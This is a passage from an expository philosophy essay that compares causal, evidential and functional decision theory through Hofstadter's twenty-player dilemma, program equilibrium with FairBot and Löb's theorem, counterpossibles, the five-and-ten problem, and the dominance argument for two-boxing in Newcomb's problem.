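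Neal disputes the comparison on different grounds. He devised an "impersonal" variant of Newcomb's problem to make causal intuitions easier to apply. He thinks that prisoner's dilemmas resemble this variant and that CDT is right to recommend defecting.

### Hofstadter's twenty friends

The best-known defence of cooperation comes from the AI researcher Douglas Hofstadter, in a June 1983 *Scientific American* column reprinted in *Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter, 1985). He describes a letter he sent to twenty friends, asking each to reply with C to cooperate or D to defect. The reply would count as that person's move against each of the other nineteen. In each pairing, two cooperators would get $3 each and two defectors $1 each. If one cooperated and the other defected, the defector would get $5 and the cooperator nothing. He told them to consult nobody and to aim only to make as much money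 as possible for themselves. Each would get $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected.

Of the first seven replies that Hofstadter recounts, five were for defecting. One of the two cooperators had tossed a coin. Sidney Nagel, who lost a night's sleep over the question, wanted to cooperate but defected because he thought that "what I do isn't going to affect what anybody else does". Martin Gardner said that it was like Newcomb's paradox, and defected with a sigh. Robert Axelrod, whose research had shown that cooperative strategies do well in *repeated* dilemmas, saw no reason to cooperate in a single round. Hofstadter, who had expected something else, extrapolates from these replies to a split of about 14 defectors to 6 cooperators, in which each defector makes $43 and each cooperator $15.

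Hofstadter thought that the defectors had missed a step. If reasoning dictates an answer, everyone who reasons correctly will reach it independently, just as students in New Hampshire and California will both get 39 when they divide 507 by 13. So either all rational players will send C or all will send D. A player who sees this only has to ask which outcome is better for her, and she gets $57 if everyone sends C but $19 if everyone sends D. Hofstadter called people who reason this way "superrational".

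One can accept that the players will choose alike without accepting that they should cooperate. Christoph Schmidt-Petri, in a conference paper first presented in 2001, points out that if the players want to maximise their payoffs, the symmetry of the game already implies that they will behave alike. A causal decision theorist agrees, but expects both to defect. Hofstadter must also assume that a player may treat the common answer as still open and settle it by comparing the results. One objection is that a schoolgirl who divides 507 by 13 does not pick the answer she would like everybody to get. An advocate of FDT can reply that decisions differ from division here, because comparing the results is the calculation that both players are carrying out.

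Even a reader who accepts the argument should hesitate before applying it to Hofstadter's friends. For a single pair with his payoffs, cooperating is worth 3m and defecting is worth m + 5(1 − m), where m is the chance that the other player makes the same choice, assuming that chance is the same for both choices. Cooperating is therefore worth more only if m is above 5/7, or about 71%. The threshold in Lewis's version is only 50.05% because one prize is a thousand times the other.

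The case with twenty players is harder still. Suppose one player believes that some of the other nineteen will reason exactly as she does, and that her choice has no bearing on what the rest do. By cooperating, she gains $2 for each partner who reasons like her, because they both cooperate instead of both defecting. She loses $1 for each of the rest who defects and $2 for each who cooperates. For cooperation to pay, she needs at least seven partners who reason like her if all the rest defect, and ten if all the rest cooperate. When 14 players defect and six cooperate, each cooperator has at most five such partners. The six would have earned more, $19 each, if they had all defected. So the argument may be sound for perfect twins and still give bad advice to people who overestimate how many others accept it. How alike two reasoners must be for the argument to apply is a separate question.

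People who reason alike also don't have to act alike. In the same column, Hofstadter imagines an oil trillionaire who invites twenty people to claim a billion dollars by telegram, but nobody gets anything if two or more reply. Sending a telegram is free and can only help the sender, so a CDT agent sends one. But nobody wins if all twenty reason this way, or if all twenty decide to stay silent. The best rule for them to share is to reply with a probability of one in twenty, which gives a 38% chance that exactly one telegram arrives. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, makes the general point that two agents with the same algorithm can both decide to toss a coin and then do different things.

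### Cooperating because the other move is unknown

Some people do cooperate in a single round, but they may not be reasoning like Hofstadter. In their 1992 paper *Thinking through uncertainty*, the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky report that many people defected when they knew the other player's choice, whichever it was, but cooperated when they did not know it.

This looks inconsistent, because the other player must have either cooperated or defected, and the subject would defect on learning either one. Such a choice violates what the statistician Leonard Savage called the sure-thing principle: if you would prefer an option whether you learned that an event occurred or that it did not, you should also prefer it when you don't know. Another paper, *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty*, explains that people may have one good reason for an option if the event occurs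 and a different good reason if it doesn't. When they don't know, they don't see either reason clearly, and they are reluctant to work through the possibilities one by one. For example, a player who knows she faces a defector defects to protect herself, and one who knows she faces a cooperator defects to collect the larger prize. A player who doesn't know which she faces may just notice that mutual cooperation would be good.

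Shafir and Tversky interpret Newcomb's problem the same way. If they are right, people may want to take one box partly because they fail to think through the two possible contents of the opaque box. Neal gives this possibility as a reason for describing the predictor's method in concrete detail.

We cannot tell from the experiment how much of the intuition to discount, though. The sure-thing principle, like dominance reasoning, fails when the event may depend on the act. Someone who thinks her choice is good evidence about a similar stranger's choice has a reason to cooperate until she learns what he chose. She would produce the same pattern that Shafir and Tversky found. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to vary how similar the players believed themselves to be. Neither explanation covers a philosopher who has carefully worked through both branches and still one-boxes.

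### Ten voters and a weekly visit to the gym

Yudkowsky and Soares think that links between choices also matter in ordinary life, and they end their paper with two examples. In the first, an agent must spend $1,000 to get to a voting booth, and she receives $1,000,000 if and only if she and nine other agents all vote. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if the ten have common knowledge that they all follow CDT, nobody will vote unless they are already convinced that the other nine will. FDT agents would see that their decisions are linked, and they would all vote.

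A CDT agent may vote even if she thinks it very unlikely that the other nine all will. If q is her probability that they all vote, voting is worth q × $1,000,000 − $1,000 to her and staying at home is worth nothing, so she votes whenever q is above 0.1%. If she thinks the nine decide independently, a 47% chance of each one voting is enough, since 0.47⁹ is just over 0.001.

Neither option dominates the other in this example, so it is not a prisoner's dilemma. Everybody voting and nobody voting are both equilibria, meaning that nobody would gain by changing her own choice alone. A group of CDT agents may end up in either, depending on what they initially expected of each other. FDT agents who know that they reason alike don't need favourable expectations, because they compare $999,000 with nothing. FDT's advantage here is only in choosing between equilibria, though the example makes it look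 greater.

A small change would make the theories clearly recommend different choices. Suppose each vote costs the voter $1,000 and pays $500 to every member of the group, including her. Voting then leaves her $500 worse off whatever the others do, so CDT agents stay at home and get nothing. If all ten vote, each gains $4,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma with ten players, and anyone who thinks the twins should cooperate should also think these ten should vote. Neal would disagree, since he holds that people in a large election should not vote if they care only about the payoffs that theorists usually assume.

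In the gym example, the reasoners who think alike are one person in different weeks. Getting fit is worth $1,000,000 to the agent and takes a few dozen visits, while skipping a visit is worth $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that a CDT agent will always skip, because she doesn't think going today is necessary or sufficient to get her future selves to go. An FDT agent sees that next week's decision will be just like this week's, so she goes, because she expects to keep making whichever choice she makes now.

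But it is hard to construct a version of the case in which a clear-headed CDT agent stays unfit. Suppose she needs exactly 30 visits and has 30 weeks left. If she has made 29 visits by the last week, one more costs her $1,000 and brings her $1,000,000, so she goes. The week before, she can foresee this, so she goes then too, and the same reasoning carries back to the first week. Or suppose that each visit makes her a little fitter. A thirtieth of the benefit is worth more than $33,000, so every visit is worth more than it costs. She will stay away if she expects to give up later no matter what she does now. She may also stay away if she has no deadline, because she can always start next week. The FDT reasoning has some force in this last case, because an agent who treats this week's answer as every week's answer will see that if she puts off starting now, she will never start.

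### Programs that read each other

People can only estimate how alike their reasoning is, but a link between two computer programs' choices can be proved. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player writes a program to play for her, and each program receives the other's source code before it cooperates or defects. Barasz and colleagues describe this game as analogous to Newcomb's problem.

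In the 1980s, Howard and R. Preston McAfee each described a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Barasz and colleagues call it CliqueBot. Moshe Tennenholtz later pointed out that two players who both submit CliqueBot are in equilibrium, and this kind of arrangement came to be called a "program equilibrium". With the twins' payoffs, each player gets $1,000,000. A player who submitted anything else would get at most $1,000, because the other's CliqueBot would defect.

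CliqueBot is a brittle, very literal version of cooperating with those who think like you. Two versions that behave the same way but differ by a single character will defect against each other. Cooperating with any program whose code is similar enough would not help, because an opponent could copy the whole program and change only the last line so that it always defects. A program could instead run the other program to see what it does, but if the other does the same, each waits for the other to finish and neither ever gives an answer.

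Barasz and colleagues solve this with a program called FairBot. FairBot looks for a proof, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that the other program will cooperate with it. Arithmetic can be used for this because logicians can encode statements about programs as statements about numbers. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise. As long as the axioms prove only truths, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so nobody can exploit it.

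Vladimir Slepnev first showed, using a theorem by the logician Martin Löb, that two FairBots cooperate with each other, although mutual defection also looks consistent. The notation □X means "there is a proof of X". By Löb's theorem, if the axioms prove "□X → X" (if there is a proof of X, then X is true), they also prove X. This is surprising because "□X → X" sounds harmless whatever X is, yet the axioms can prove it only for statements that they can prove anyway.

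The proof treats the two FairBots as separate programs. Let A be the statement that the first cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

1. Each program cooperates if there is a proof that the other does. So □A → B, and □B → A.
2. It follows that if A and B both have proofs, both are true: (□A & □B) → (A & B).
3. Anyone with a proof of "A and B" can extract a proof of each: □(A & B) → (□A & □B).
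4. Steps 3 and 2 together give □(A & B) → (A & B).
5. By Löb's theorem, the axioms prove A & B.

Each program finds a proof of this kind and cooperates, without assuming at the start that the other will. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) presents a shorter argument for the case where the two programs are exact copies. Let P be the statement that FairBot cooperates with FairBot. By FairBot's definition, □P → P, and Löb's theorem then gives P.

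No real program can search every possible proof, but Barasz and colleagues note that a FairBot that checks proofs only up to some length will still cooperate with its counterpart if the limit is high enough. Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) concerns the version of Löb's theorem that applies to such limited agents.

FairBot cooperates with a much wider range of programs than CliqueBot does, including versions of itself in other programming languages and even some that use different axioms. Its weakness is that it also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everybody, and so passes up an extra $1,000. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it and would defect against a program that always defects. For the second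 proof, it may also assume that the ordinary axioms are consistent, which those axioms cannot prove about themselves. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with its own copies, defects against CooperateBot, and cannot be exploited. This is roughly how FDT's defenders want an agent to behave, because it rewards conditional cooperation but not cooperation that would have happened regardless.

These results show that two reasoners can each establish what the other will do without any signal passing between their decisions. They give less support to the idea that reasoners who notice the link will settle on the outcome that is better for both. FairBot does not use the payoffs in its decision. A program with the opposite default would defect if it could prove that the other will defect, and otherwise cooperate. Two copies of it will defect against each other, by the same five steps with "defects"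 in place of "cooperates", even though the program sounds more generous than FairBot. FairBots do well because their designer had them search for a proof of cooperation instead of a proof of defection.

The designer can be a causal decision theorist. The code she submits is an input to the other player's program, so her choice causally affects what that program does. If she expects to face FairBot, she gets $1,000,000 by submitting FairBot and only $1,000 by submitting a program that always defects, so under CDT she should submit FairBot. The twins, in their separate rooms, cannot causally affect each other's choices.

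## How functional decision theory turns these intuitions into a calculation

To recommend that the twins cooperate and that Newcomb's agent leave the $1,000, a decision theory needs hypotheticals in which the twin's move and the predictor's forecast change with the agent's choice. Whether the agent has the smoking lesion must not change. FDT constructs these hypotheticals by changing one step in a standard version of CDT.

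### The blank in the expected value formula

On all three theories, an agent should choose the act with the highest expected value. Yudkowsky and Soares write the shared part as

EU(a) = Σ P(a ↪ o) · u(o)

Here a is an act, o is a possible outcome, u(o) is how much she values that outcome, and P(a ↪ o) is the probability of o in the hypothetical where she does a. Each theory interprets the hooked arrow differently. EDT uses conditional probability, and CDT uses what the act would cause. James Joyce proved in 1999 that an agent whose preferences and beliefs satisfy certain axioms will maximise a quantity of this form. His theorem does not specify how to construct the hypotheticals, so FDT can construct them in a third way and still be a theory of expected value.

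Yudkowsky and Soares think of hypotheticals as notes on scratch paper. The agent makes them from her beliefs, uses them to compare her options, and then throws them away. She does not have to believe that each one describes a way the world could really have been.

### Causal graphs and the "do" operation

To make CDT precise, they use computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal graphs, which have a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. For example, low air pressure makes a barometer's needle drop and also brings storms, so arrows run from pressure to needle and from pressure to storm. Someone who sees the needle drop should therefore expect a storm, unless they pushed it down themselves.

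Pearl's "do" operation represents pushing the needle. It sets a variable to a chosen value, erases the arrows leading into that variable, and recalculates only the variables downstream. So although P(storm | needle low) is high, P(storm | do(needle low)) is just the usual chance of a storm.

In a CDT agent's graph of Newcomb's problem, her predisposition to choose one way or the other has arrows to both her act and the forecast. The forecast determines what is in the opaque box, and the contents and the act together determine the payoff. When she evaluates one-boxing, she applies "do" to the act. This erases the arrow from her predisposition into the act, so the forecast doesn't change, and two-boxing again pays $1,000 more.

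An FDT agent performs the same operation on a different node. Her graph replaces the predisposition node with one for the output of her decision function, with arrows from that node to her act and to the forecast.

- CDT: choose the a that maximises E[V | do(act = a)].
- FDT: choose the a that maximises E[V | do(FDT(P, G) = a)].

V is the payoff, and E[V | …] is its expected value given the condition after the bar. P is the agent's probabilities, G is her graph, and FDT(P, G) is the decision function's output for inputs P and G. Her observations are also inputs, which matters when she has to decide how to react to them. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares sum up the difference as "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action."

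In Newcomb's problem, setting the function's output to one-boxing makes the agent take one box and gives the opaque box a 99% chance of being full, while setting it to two-boxing makes her take both and lowers that chance to 1%. EDT uses the same probabilities, so under both theories one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000, and the agent takes one box. (The 2017 paper gives $999,000 for the EDT agent's one-boxing, but this is an error, since it uses the same 99% for her.) The two theories lead to different choices in the smoking lesion problem, where the FDT agent's graph has no arrow from her decision function to the cancer.

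A CDT agent would pay to bind herself before the forecast is made because her predisposition influences it. By the time she chooses, that predisposition is in the past, so she treats it as fixed. The output of a mathematical function does not occur at any particular time, and FDT's defenders say she may treat it as open while she is still computing it.

### When all three theories agree

Most decisions don't require anyone to choose between these formulas. Yudkowsky and Soares show that EDT, CDT and FDT agree whenever the act itself causes every correlation between the act and the rest of the world. (They make an exception for the correlation between the act and the function's output, since the output is what produces the act.) Under that condition,

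E[V | a] = E[V | do(act = a)] = E[V | do(FDT(P, G) = a)].

The student deciding whether to study is an example. If studying causes the whole gap between his 90% and 40% chances of passing, then studying is worth 80 and not studying is worth 40 on every theory.

Now suppose studying adds only five percentage points, and the rest of the gap exists because conscientious students both study more and do better anyway. Studying then gains him 5 but loses him 10, so under CDT he should not study. Under EDT he still compares 80 with 40, unless he already knows how conscientious he is. FDT gives the same answer as CDT as long as his conscientiousness does not depend on what his decision function returns.

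The condition guarantees that the theories agree, but they can also agree without it. Suppose Newcomb's predictor is right 50.02% of the time. The forecast then correlates with the choice, although the choice does not cause it. Under EDT and FDT, one-boxing is worth $500,200 and two-boxing is worth $500,800, so both theories still recommend taking two boxes, as CDT does.

### A model that refers to itself

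FDT(P, G) is a node in the graph G, so its name refers to the graph that contains it. The agent can still begin deciding without already knowing the result, because she only needs a name for the output and can leave its value blank, as a student writes x for an unknown number.

Nor does her model need to contain a copy of itself, which contains another copy, and so on for ever. Stephen Kleene's second recursion theorem, from 1938, shows how to build data structures that contain accurate descriptions of themselves. Programmers call the technique quining, and it works in English too:

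Write these words twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write these words twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction ends up with a copy of the instruction.

An FDT agent who foresees that she will one-box is 99% sure that the box is full, but she still doesn't change her mind and take the other $1,000 as well. This is because, to evaluate two-boxing, she sets the function's output to two-boxing, and the forecast changes with it, however sure she is that the output is really one-boxing. An EDT agent who was certain that she would one-box could not evaluate two-boxing, because she would have to condition on an event with probability zero, which means dividing by zero.

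### Who draws the arrows

FDT recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem only because of the arrow from the decision function to the forecast. Without that arrow, the same formula recommends taking both. A causal decision theorist can therefore accept the calculation but deny that the arrow belongs there. The formula lets us calculate with the intuition about predictors, but it gives no further reason to believe it.

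Yudkowsky and Soares first write FDT with an operation called "true", which would take a logical sentence and update the agent's probabilities to represent a world where that sentence holds. The agent could use it to ask how likely the Riemann hypothesis would be if the twin prime conjecture were false, or what would be in the box if her function returned "two boxes". They acknowledge that they don't know how to define such an operation, so they instead require the agent to start with a graph of logical dependencies, just as CDT requires a graph of causal ones.

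Pearl explains how people can learn the causal arrows in a CDT graph from observation and experiment, but nobody has explained how to learn the other arrows in an FDT graph. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory, and they are not sure that a satisfactory solution would fit within Pearl's framework.

They take some comfort from the fact that mathematicians readily reason about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though that supposition may be contradictory. The example helps an agent who has not yet worked out what she will do, but it is less help to one who is already nearly certain of her own output, because she has to suppose something she believes is impossible. Her position is more like that of someone who asks how elliptic curves would behave if Fermat's last theorem were false, another of their examples.

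### Supposing the impossible

A counterpossible is a conditional whose "if" clause could not have been true. Under the standard theory of conditionals, due to Stalnaker and Lewis, "if A were the case, B would be" is true when B holds in the possible worlds most like ours in which A holds. If there are no worlds in which A holds, the conditional counts as true whatever B is, so every counterpossible is true. An FDT agent using this theory would conclude that if her function returned "two boxes" she would get $1,000, that she would get $1,001,000, and that she would get nothing.

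Yudkowsky and Soares consider a workaround that leads back to the same problem. The agent could ask what would happen if she used a *different* function, which is possible. She would work out how well she would do with each alternative and copy the behaviour of the best. But the predictor has studied the function she actually uses. If she imagines replacing that function only in her own head, the forecast stays the same and she might as well take both boxes. To make the forecast change, she has to imagine that the predictor's model of her actual function behaves like the replacement, which is the same impossible supposition as before.

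In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Kocurek, a philosopher who favours CDT, accepts FDT's verdicts for the sake of argument and asks whether FDT needs counterpossibles to reach them. The phrase "my decision algorithm" can refer to one particular function, which could not have had another output. It can also refer to whichever function I happen to use, just as "the prime minister" can refer to whoever holds the office. On the second reading, "if my algorithm had recommended two boxes" describes a possible world in which I reason differently. Kocurek argues that this reading is enough for FDT to recommend one-boxing, smoking and staying in Damascus.

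It also fits human beings better, because people rarely know what function describes their reasoning. According to Kocurek, the two readings are equivalent only if the agent is certain that she would still be using the same function if its output had been different. A person might become certain of this through years of therapy, a series of brain scans, or total conviction that one decision theory is right. An artificial agent that could read its own source code might also be certain, and FDT was developed partly with such agents in mind.

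Kocurek's suggestion works well for a predictor who examines the agent. If the agent had used another function, the predictor would have examined that one instead, so the forecast would have been different for an ordinary causal reason. The suggestion works less well for twins. If one twin had reasoned differently, it does not follow that the other would have, especially if they came to reason alike independently, as the human and alien calculators did. To show that the twins should cooperate, FDT's defenders need a single change that affects both, and a change in the output of the twins' shared function would do this. So Kocurek's reading avoids impossible suppositions, but it also seems unable to handle some of the cases that motivated FDT.

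Kocurek thinks the problem is solvable even where counterpossibles are unavoidable, and replies to two objections. One, from Schwarz, is that supposing the impossible can break the rules of probability. If an agent supposes that A is both true and false, she seems to give both A and not-A a probability of 1, although the two probabilities must add up to 1. Kocurek answers that the theorist who states the rules uses "not" in the ordinary way, while the agent who makes the odd supposition may be using it in another. Once we distinguish the two uses, her probabilities can obey the theorist's rules.

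The other objection is that nobody has said how an agent could find out which counterpossibles are true. Kocurek suggests treating an impossible supposition as a temporary change in what some words mean. For example, we can understand "if 6288 + 1048 were 3159" by supposing that the plus sign stood for a different rule. The agent then checks what else holds under that reinterpretation. Kocurek admits that only some reinterpretations are reasonable and that context determines which, so the problem "lingers". For Newcomb's problem, we would still need a reason to prefer a reinterpretation that changes the forecast along with the choice.

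Kocurek also suggests that artificial agents might learn which graphs to use by finding out which ones earn them the most across a range of typical problems. That would be a method, but it would justify the arrows by the winnings of the agents who use them. Causal decision theorists dispute whether such winnings show that a choice is rational.

Logicians are still working on counterpossibles. In *Stratified Counterpossible Logic*, Huang and Wen (2026) object that existing systems don't separate different kinds of impossibility. They hold that gold could not have had atomic number 50, but that someone who supposes it did can still use ordinary logic to conclude that it would be a metal, while someone who supposes an outright contradiction can't rely on ordinary logic. Their system therefore has three layers of worlds: possible worlds, worlds that violate only deep facts about the nature of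 things, and worlds where logic itself may fail. They prove that the system is sound, complete and decidable.

A conditional is true in this system if its "then" clause holds in every world that a "selection function" picks out for its "if" clause. An extended version requires the function to pick out at least one world, so no conditional is true merely because there was nothing to check. This would give FDT a consistent language in which some counterpossibles are true and others false. But the selection function, like FDT's graph, is an input. Huang and Wen's rules permit a function that picks out worlds where the forecast matches the agent's imagined output, and they also permit one that picks out worlds where it doesn't.

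### The five-and-ten problem

If nobody supplies a graph, a computer program might try to deduce the consequences of its actions from logic alone. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) shows how badly this can go, using the example of an agent that can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money.

The agent and its tiny universe are two programs that can refer to each other's code. The universe returns the amount that the agent takes. The agent spends a long time searching for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds such a proof with x greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. This design looks sensible, since taking the $5 is plainly not the better choice and there should be no proof that it is.

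But in formal logic, "if X, then Y" is true whenever X is false. Let P be the sentence "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0".

1. Suppose that P has a proof.
2. Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.
3. The universe then returns $5, so the first half of P is true. The second half is true as well, because the agent does not take the $10.
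4. So if P has a proof, P is true. The axioms are strong enough to prove this whole argument, so they prove □P → P.
5. By Löb's theorem, the axioms prove P. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

The agent rejects the $10 because it has proved that if it takes the $10, it gets nothing. This conditional is true, but only because the agent rejects the $10. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Löb's theorem also explains why two FairBots cooperate, and in that case a proof that makes itself true has a good result.

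The design may look rigged, because the agent takes the $10 only by default. Demski and Garrabrant therefore consider an agent that searches for any proof about the outcomes of its acts, starting with the shortest, and takes the act with the better outcome. This agent takes the $10 in the simple universe. If we replace that universe with one that behaves identically but is harder to analyse, the shortest proof may again be spurious.

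Uncertainty doesn't reliably fix the problem either. An agent that is only 95% sure of its situation can go through the same argument within that 95%. Suppose instead that an agent always turns left, and knows it would turn right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits and drove it insane. It can now work out what to expect if it turns right, but it expects insanity, which would be a bad reason for always turning left.

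An older remedy is the "chicken rule", which a commenter mentions in the online discussion *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*. An agent that follows it takes the $10 if it proves that it will take the $5. If the axioms prove only truths, no such proof can exist, because the agent would then take the $10 and make the proof's conclusion false. The rule keeps the agent from knowing its choice in advance, and so from treating one of its options as already ruled out. The LessWrong post *a possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* instead argues that the agent should not infer an option's value from the fact that it chooses that option.

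Pearl's "do" operation avoids the trap by erasing the arrows into the chosen node and following the arrows out of it. In a graph where the bill determines the payoff, setting the act to "take the $10" gives $10, whatever the agent knows about itself. So an FDT agent that already has a good graph has no trouble with this problem. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a person who describes a decision problem from outside has already done most of the work by dividing the world into an agent and everything else. Whoever draws an FDT agent's graph makes this division for the agent.

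The agent might be able to learn the graph by experiment. Demski and Garrabrant consider an agent that occasionally takes a random action and observes the result. It must not be able to predict when it will do this, or it could treat those occasions as a special case and learn nothing from them. Over many similar games, it would learn that the $10 bill is worth $10.

They also describe where the method fails. An applicant for a security guard job is interviewed by an excellent judge of character. She might gain from a theft committed on a rare random impulse, because the interviewer may not be able to foresee it, but a settled readiness to steal would lose her the job. Experimenting with random acts would therefore mislead her about the consequences of stealing for her usual reasons.

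Newcomb's problem seems to have the same feature. An agent who let a truly random coin choose her boxes would find no connection between her choice and the forecast, since the predictor could not foresee the coin. Randomised experiments are a very good way to learn causal arrows, but here randomising would break the link that FDT's arrow represents. The data would support CDT's graph, and an FDT agent would need some other reason to draw her own graph.

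### Impossible acts in a deterministic world

FDT's defenders answer the objection that it has agents imagine impossibilities by arguing that CDT does too if the world is deterministic. The past and the laws of nature would then together fix everything that happens, so a CDT agent who compares two acts would imagine at least one that she cannot perform. In an exchange that MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published about his paper with Levinstein, Soares argues that *any* deterministic algorithm has to do this, since it considers several acts and will perform only one. He thinks the question is which impossibilities to imagine, and that CDT agents imagine the wrong ones when they imagine escaping Death. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that any objection in principle to "controlling" the output of a function applies equally to a deterministic CDT agent's control of her own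 act.

An obvious answer is that the two impossibilities differ in kind. A world in which you raise your arm after all is possible, because its past or its laws could be slightly different from ours, but there is no possible world in which the same function returns a different output for the same inputs. Indeterminism would not help FDT either, since the output of a fixed function on fixed inputs would still be necessary.

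Determinism makes CDT harder to defend than this answer suggests. As Schwarz explains in a blog post, *Decision-making under determinism*, CDT requires you to hold fixed whatever you cannot causally affect, including the distant past and the laws of nature. In a deterministic world, these together entail what you will do, so you cannot consistently hold both fixed and vary your act. Gallow, in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, presents the problem as a choice between two claims about what would have happened if you had chosen differently: that no law would have been violated, and that the universe would have started in the same way. Both seem true when we hold fixed whatever your choice doesn't cause, but standard theories of conditionals must reject one of them if determinism is true.

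The conflict can affect what CDT recommends. *Confession of a causal decision theorist* (Elga, 2022) adapts a case from Ahmed (2013). Let D be the claim that certain deterministic regularities, such as Newton's mechanics, are laws of nature without exceptions. You can raise your hand to endorse D or keep it down to deny D, and you only want to be right. Since your evidence favours D, you should clearly endorse it.

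Suppose we evaluate the options as Lewis did, by imagining that a small miracle let you act differently. If D is true, any act other than the one you actually perform would have broken the laws and made D false.

| | You endorse D | You deny D |
|---|---|---|
| D is true, and you will in fact endorse it | Right | Right |
| D is true, and you will in fact deny it | Wrong | Wrong |
| D is false | Wrong | Right |

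In the first row, denying D would have been right because the miracle would have made D false. Denying D is never worse than endorsing it and is better if D is false, so denying it has the higher expected value unless you are completely certain of D. Williamson and Sandgren (2021), in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, describe this as a bias in CDT against deterministic laws. But they blame the standard treatment of conditionals and think CDT can survive if its defenders repair that treatment.

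A causal decision theorist could instead hold the laws fixed and let the past vary. McNamara notes in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism* that people have built counterexamples from this possibility as well as from broken laws. In *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, Schwarz says that Ahmed's bet on the laws seriously threatens CDT but his bet on the past does not.

Umeå University's *Law Abiding Causal Decision Theory* (2020), the announcement of a talk Sandgren gave on the joint work, lists three proposed repairs. The first makes "the laws" refer rigidly to the actual laws, the second evaluates conditionals using impossible worlds, and the third describes causal dependence without conditionals. Sandgren and Williamson consider all three promising. Schwarz thinks the second has costs of its own. If it is nevertheless the right repair, CDT needs a theory of counterpossibles,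 as FDT does.

Others look for a solution in deliberation. In *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, Sandgren and Williamson argue that an agent can still reason about what would happen if she acted otherwise, provided she separates the conditionals relevant to her decision from those that are not. In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco defends CDT by treating the laws as predictors of the agent's choice, which makes the bet on the laws resemble Newcomb's problem.

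The version of CDT that Yudkowsky and Soares use for comparison handles the bet on the laws easily. D is not downstream of the act in the graph, so "do" does not change its probability, and the agent endorses D. But in a deterministic world, she is imagining the actual past, the actual laws and a different act, which contradict each other. The "do" operation still works because it recalculates only what is downstream of the act, without checking whether the result is consistent with everything else.

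So Yudkowsky and Soares are right that imagining something impossible does not by itself disqualify a method of choosing. But they overstate the similarity when they say that CDT and FDT face analogous difficulties. CDT runs into trouble in unusual bets about laws or the remote past, and its agents can usually learn the arrows in their graphs by experiment. Whenever FDT's recommendations differ from CDT's, they rely on supposing that a function had a different output, and FDT's defenders cannot yet say how an agent should find out what else would then change.

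## The causal reply that a choice cannot change what is settled

FDT's defenders ask an agent in Newcomb's problem to imagine that the forecast would have been different if her decision function had a different output. Causal decision theorists see no reason for her to do so, because the predictor has already filled the opaque box or left it empty, and nothing she does now will change its contents.

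### The case for taking both boxes

Nozick illustrated this argument in 1969 by supposing that the boxes have a glass back. A friend behind them can see whether the million is there, but she can't tell you. If it is there, she hopes you will take both boxes, because you will get $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If it isn't, she still hopes you will take both, because you will get $1,000 instead of nothing. So you know, without asking, that someone who knows more than you do would advise you to take both.

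Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, based their version of the reply on what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently. Suppose she takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty. On their account, if she had taken only the opaque box, the forecast would have been the same and she would have left with nothing. According to a critical paper, *Two-boxing is irrational*, they hold this even of an "infallible" predictor, by which they mean one who in fact always predicts correctly. A perfect record doesn't imply that the predictor would also have been right about choices people didn't make.

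In English, we sometimes reason backwards from an act to what came before it. The same paper gives the example of a man obsessive about getting eight hours' sleep, who went to bed at midnight and got up at eight. It seems true that if he had got up at six, he would have gone to bed at ten. But the paper does not rely on this example, because Gibbard and Harper can stipulate that their conditionals don't work this way. The dispute is about which conditionals should guide a choice, and we can't settle that by appealing to English grammar.

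In his 1981 paper "Causal Decision Theory", Lewis accused followers of EDT of trying to "manage the news". Taking one box gives the agent good news about the opaque box but doesn't put anything in the box. FDT's defenders make the same complaint about an EDT agent who gives up smoking, but they deny that the complaint applies to their own theory.

### Whether dominance is an independent reason

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the dominance argument only restates CDT. Two-boxing pays more in every state of the world if the agent varies her act and holds fixed everything the act does not cause. It pays less if she varies the output of her decision function and holds fixed the link between that output and the forecast. They conclude that every way of constructing hypotheticals has its own notion of dominance, so dominance cannot be a neutral test. For instance, refusing to smoke "dominates"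 smoking if dominance is defined by conditional expected value. They also suspect that dominance became important only because CDT and EDT each lose money in some famous problem, so philosophers needed another way to choose between them.

They are right that dominance alone cannot settle the choice. The case of the student and his exam showed that dominance is reliable only for states that are independent of the act, and the two sides disagree about which states those are.

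However, the evidential notion of dominance only renames EDT's ranking, since it compares two averages, whereas dominance compares options state by state. The functional notion does compare options state by state, but it does not favour one-boxing against a predictor who is right 99% of the time, because the states that an FDT agent can hold fixed are whether the forecast is right or wrong.

| | Forecast is right (99%) | Forecast is wrong (1%) |
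|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Neither row dominates the other. One-boxing has the higher expected value because the first column is much more likely, but it dominates only if the predictor is perfect, which eliminates the second column. FDT's defenders can reject the causal theorist's dominance argument, but they have no dominance argument of their own in the standard problem.

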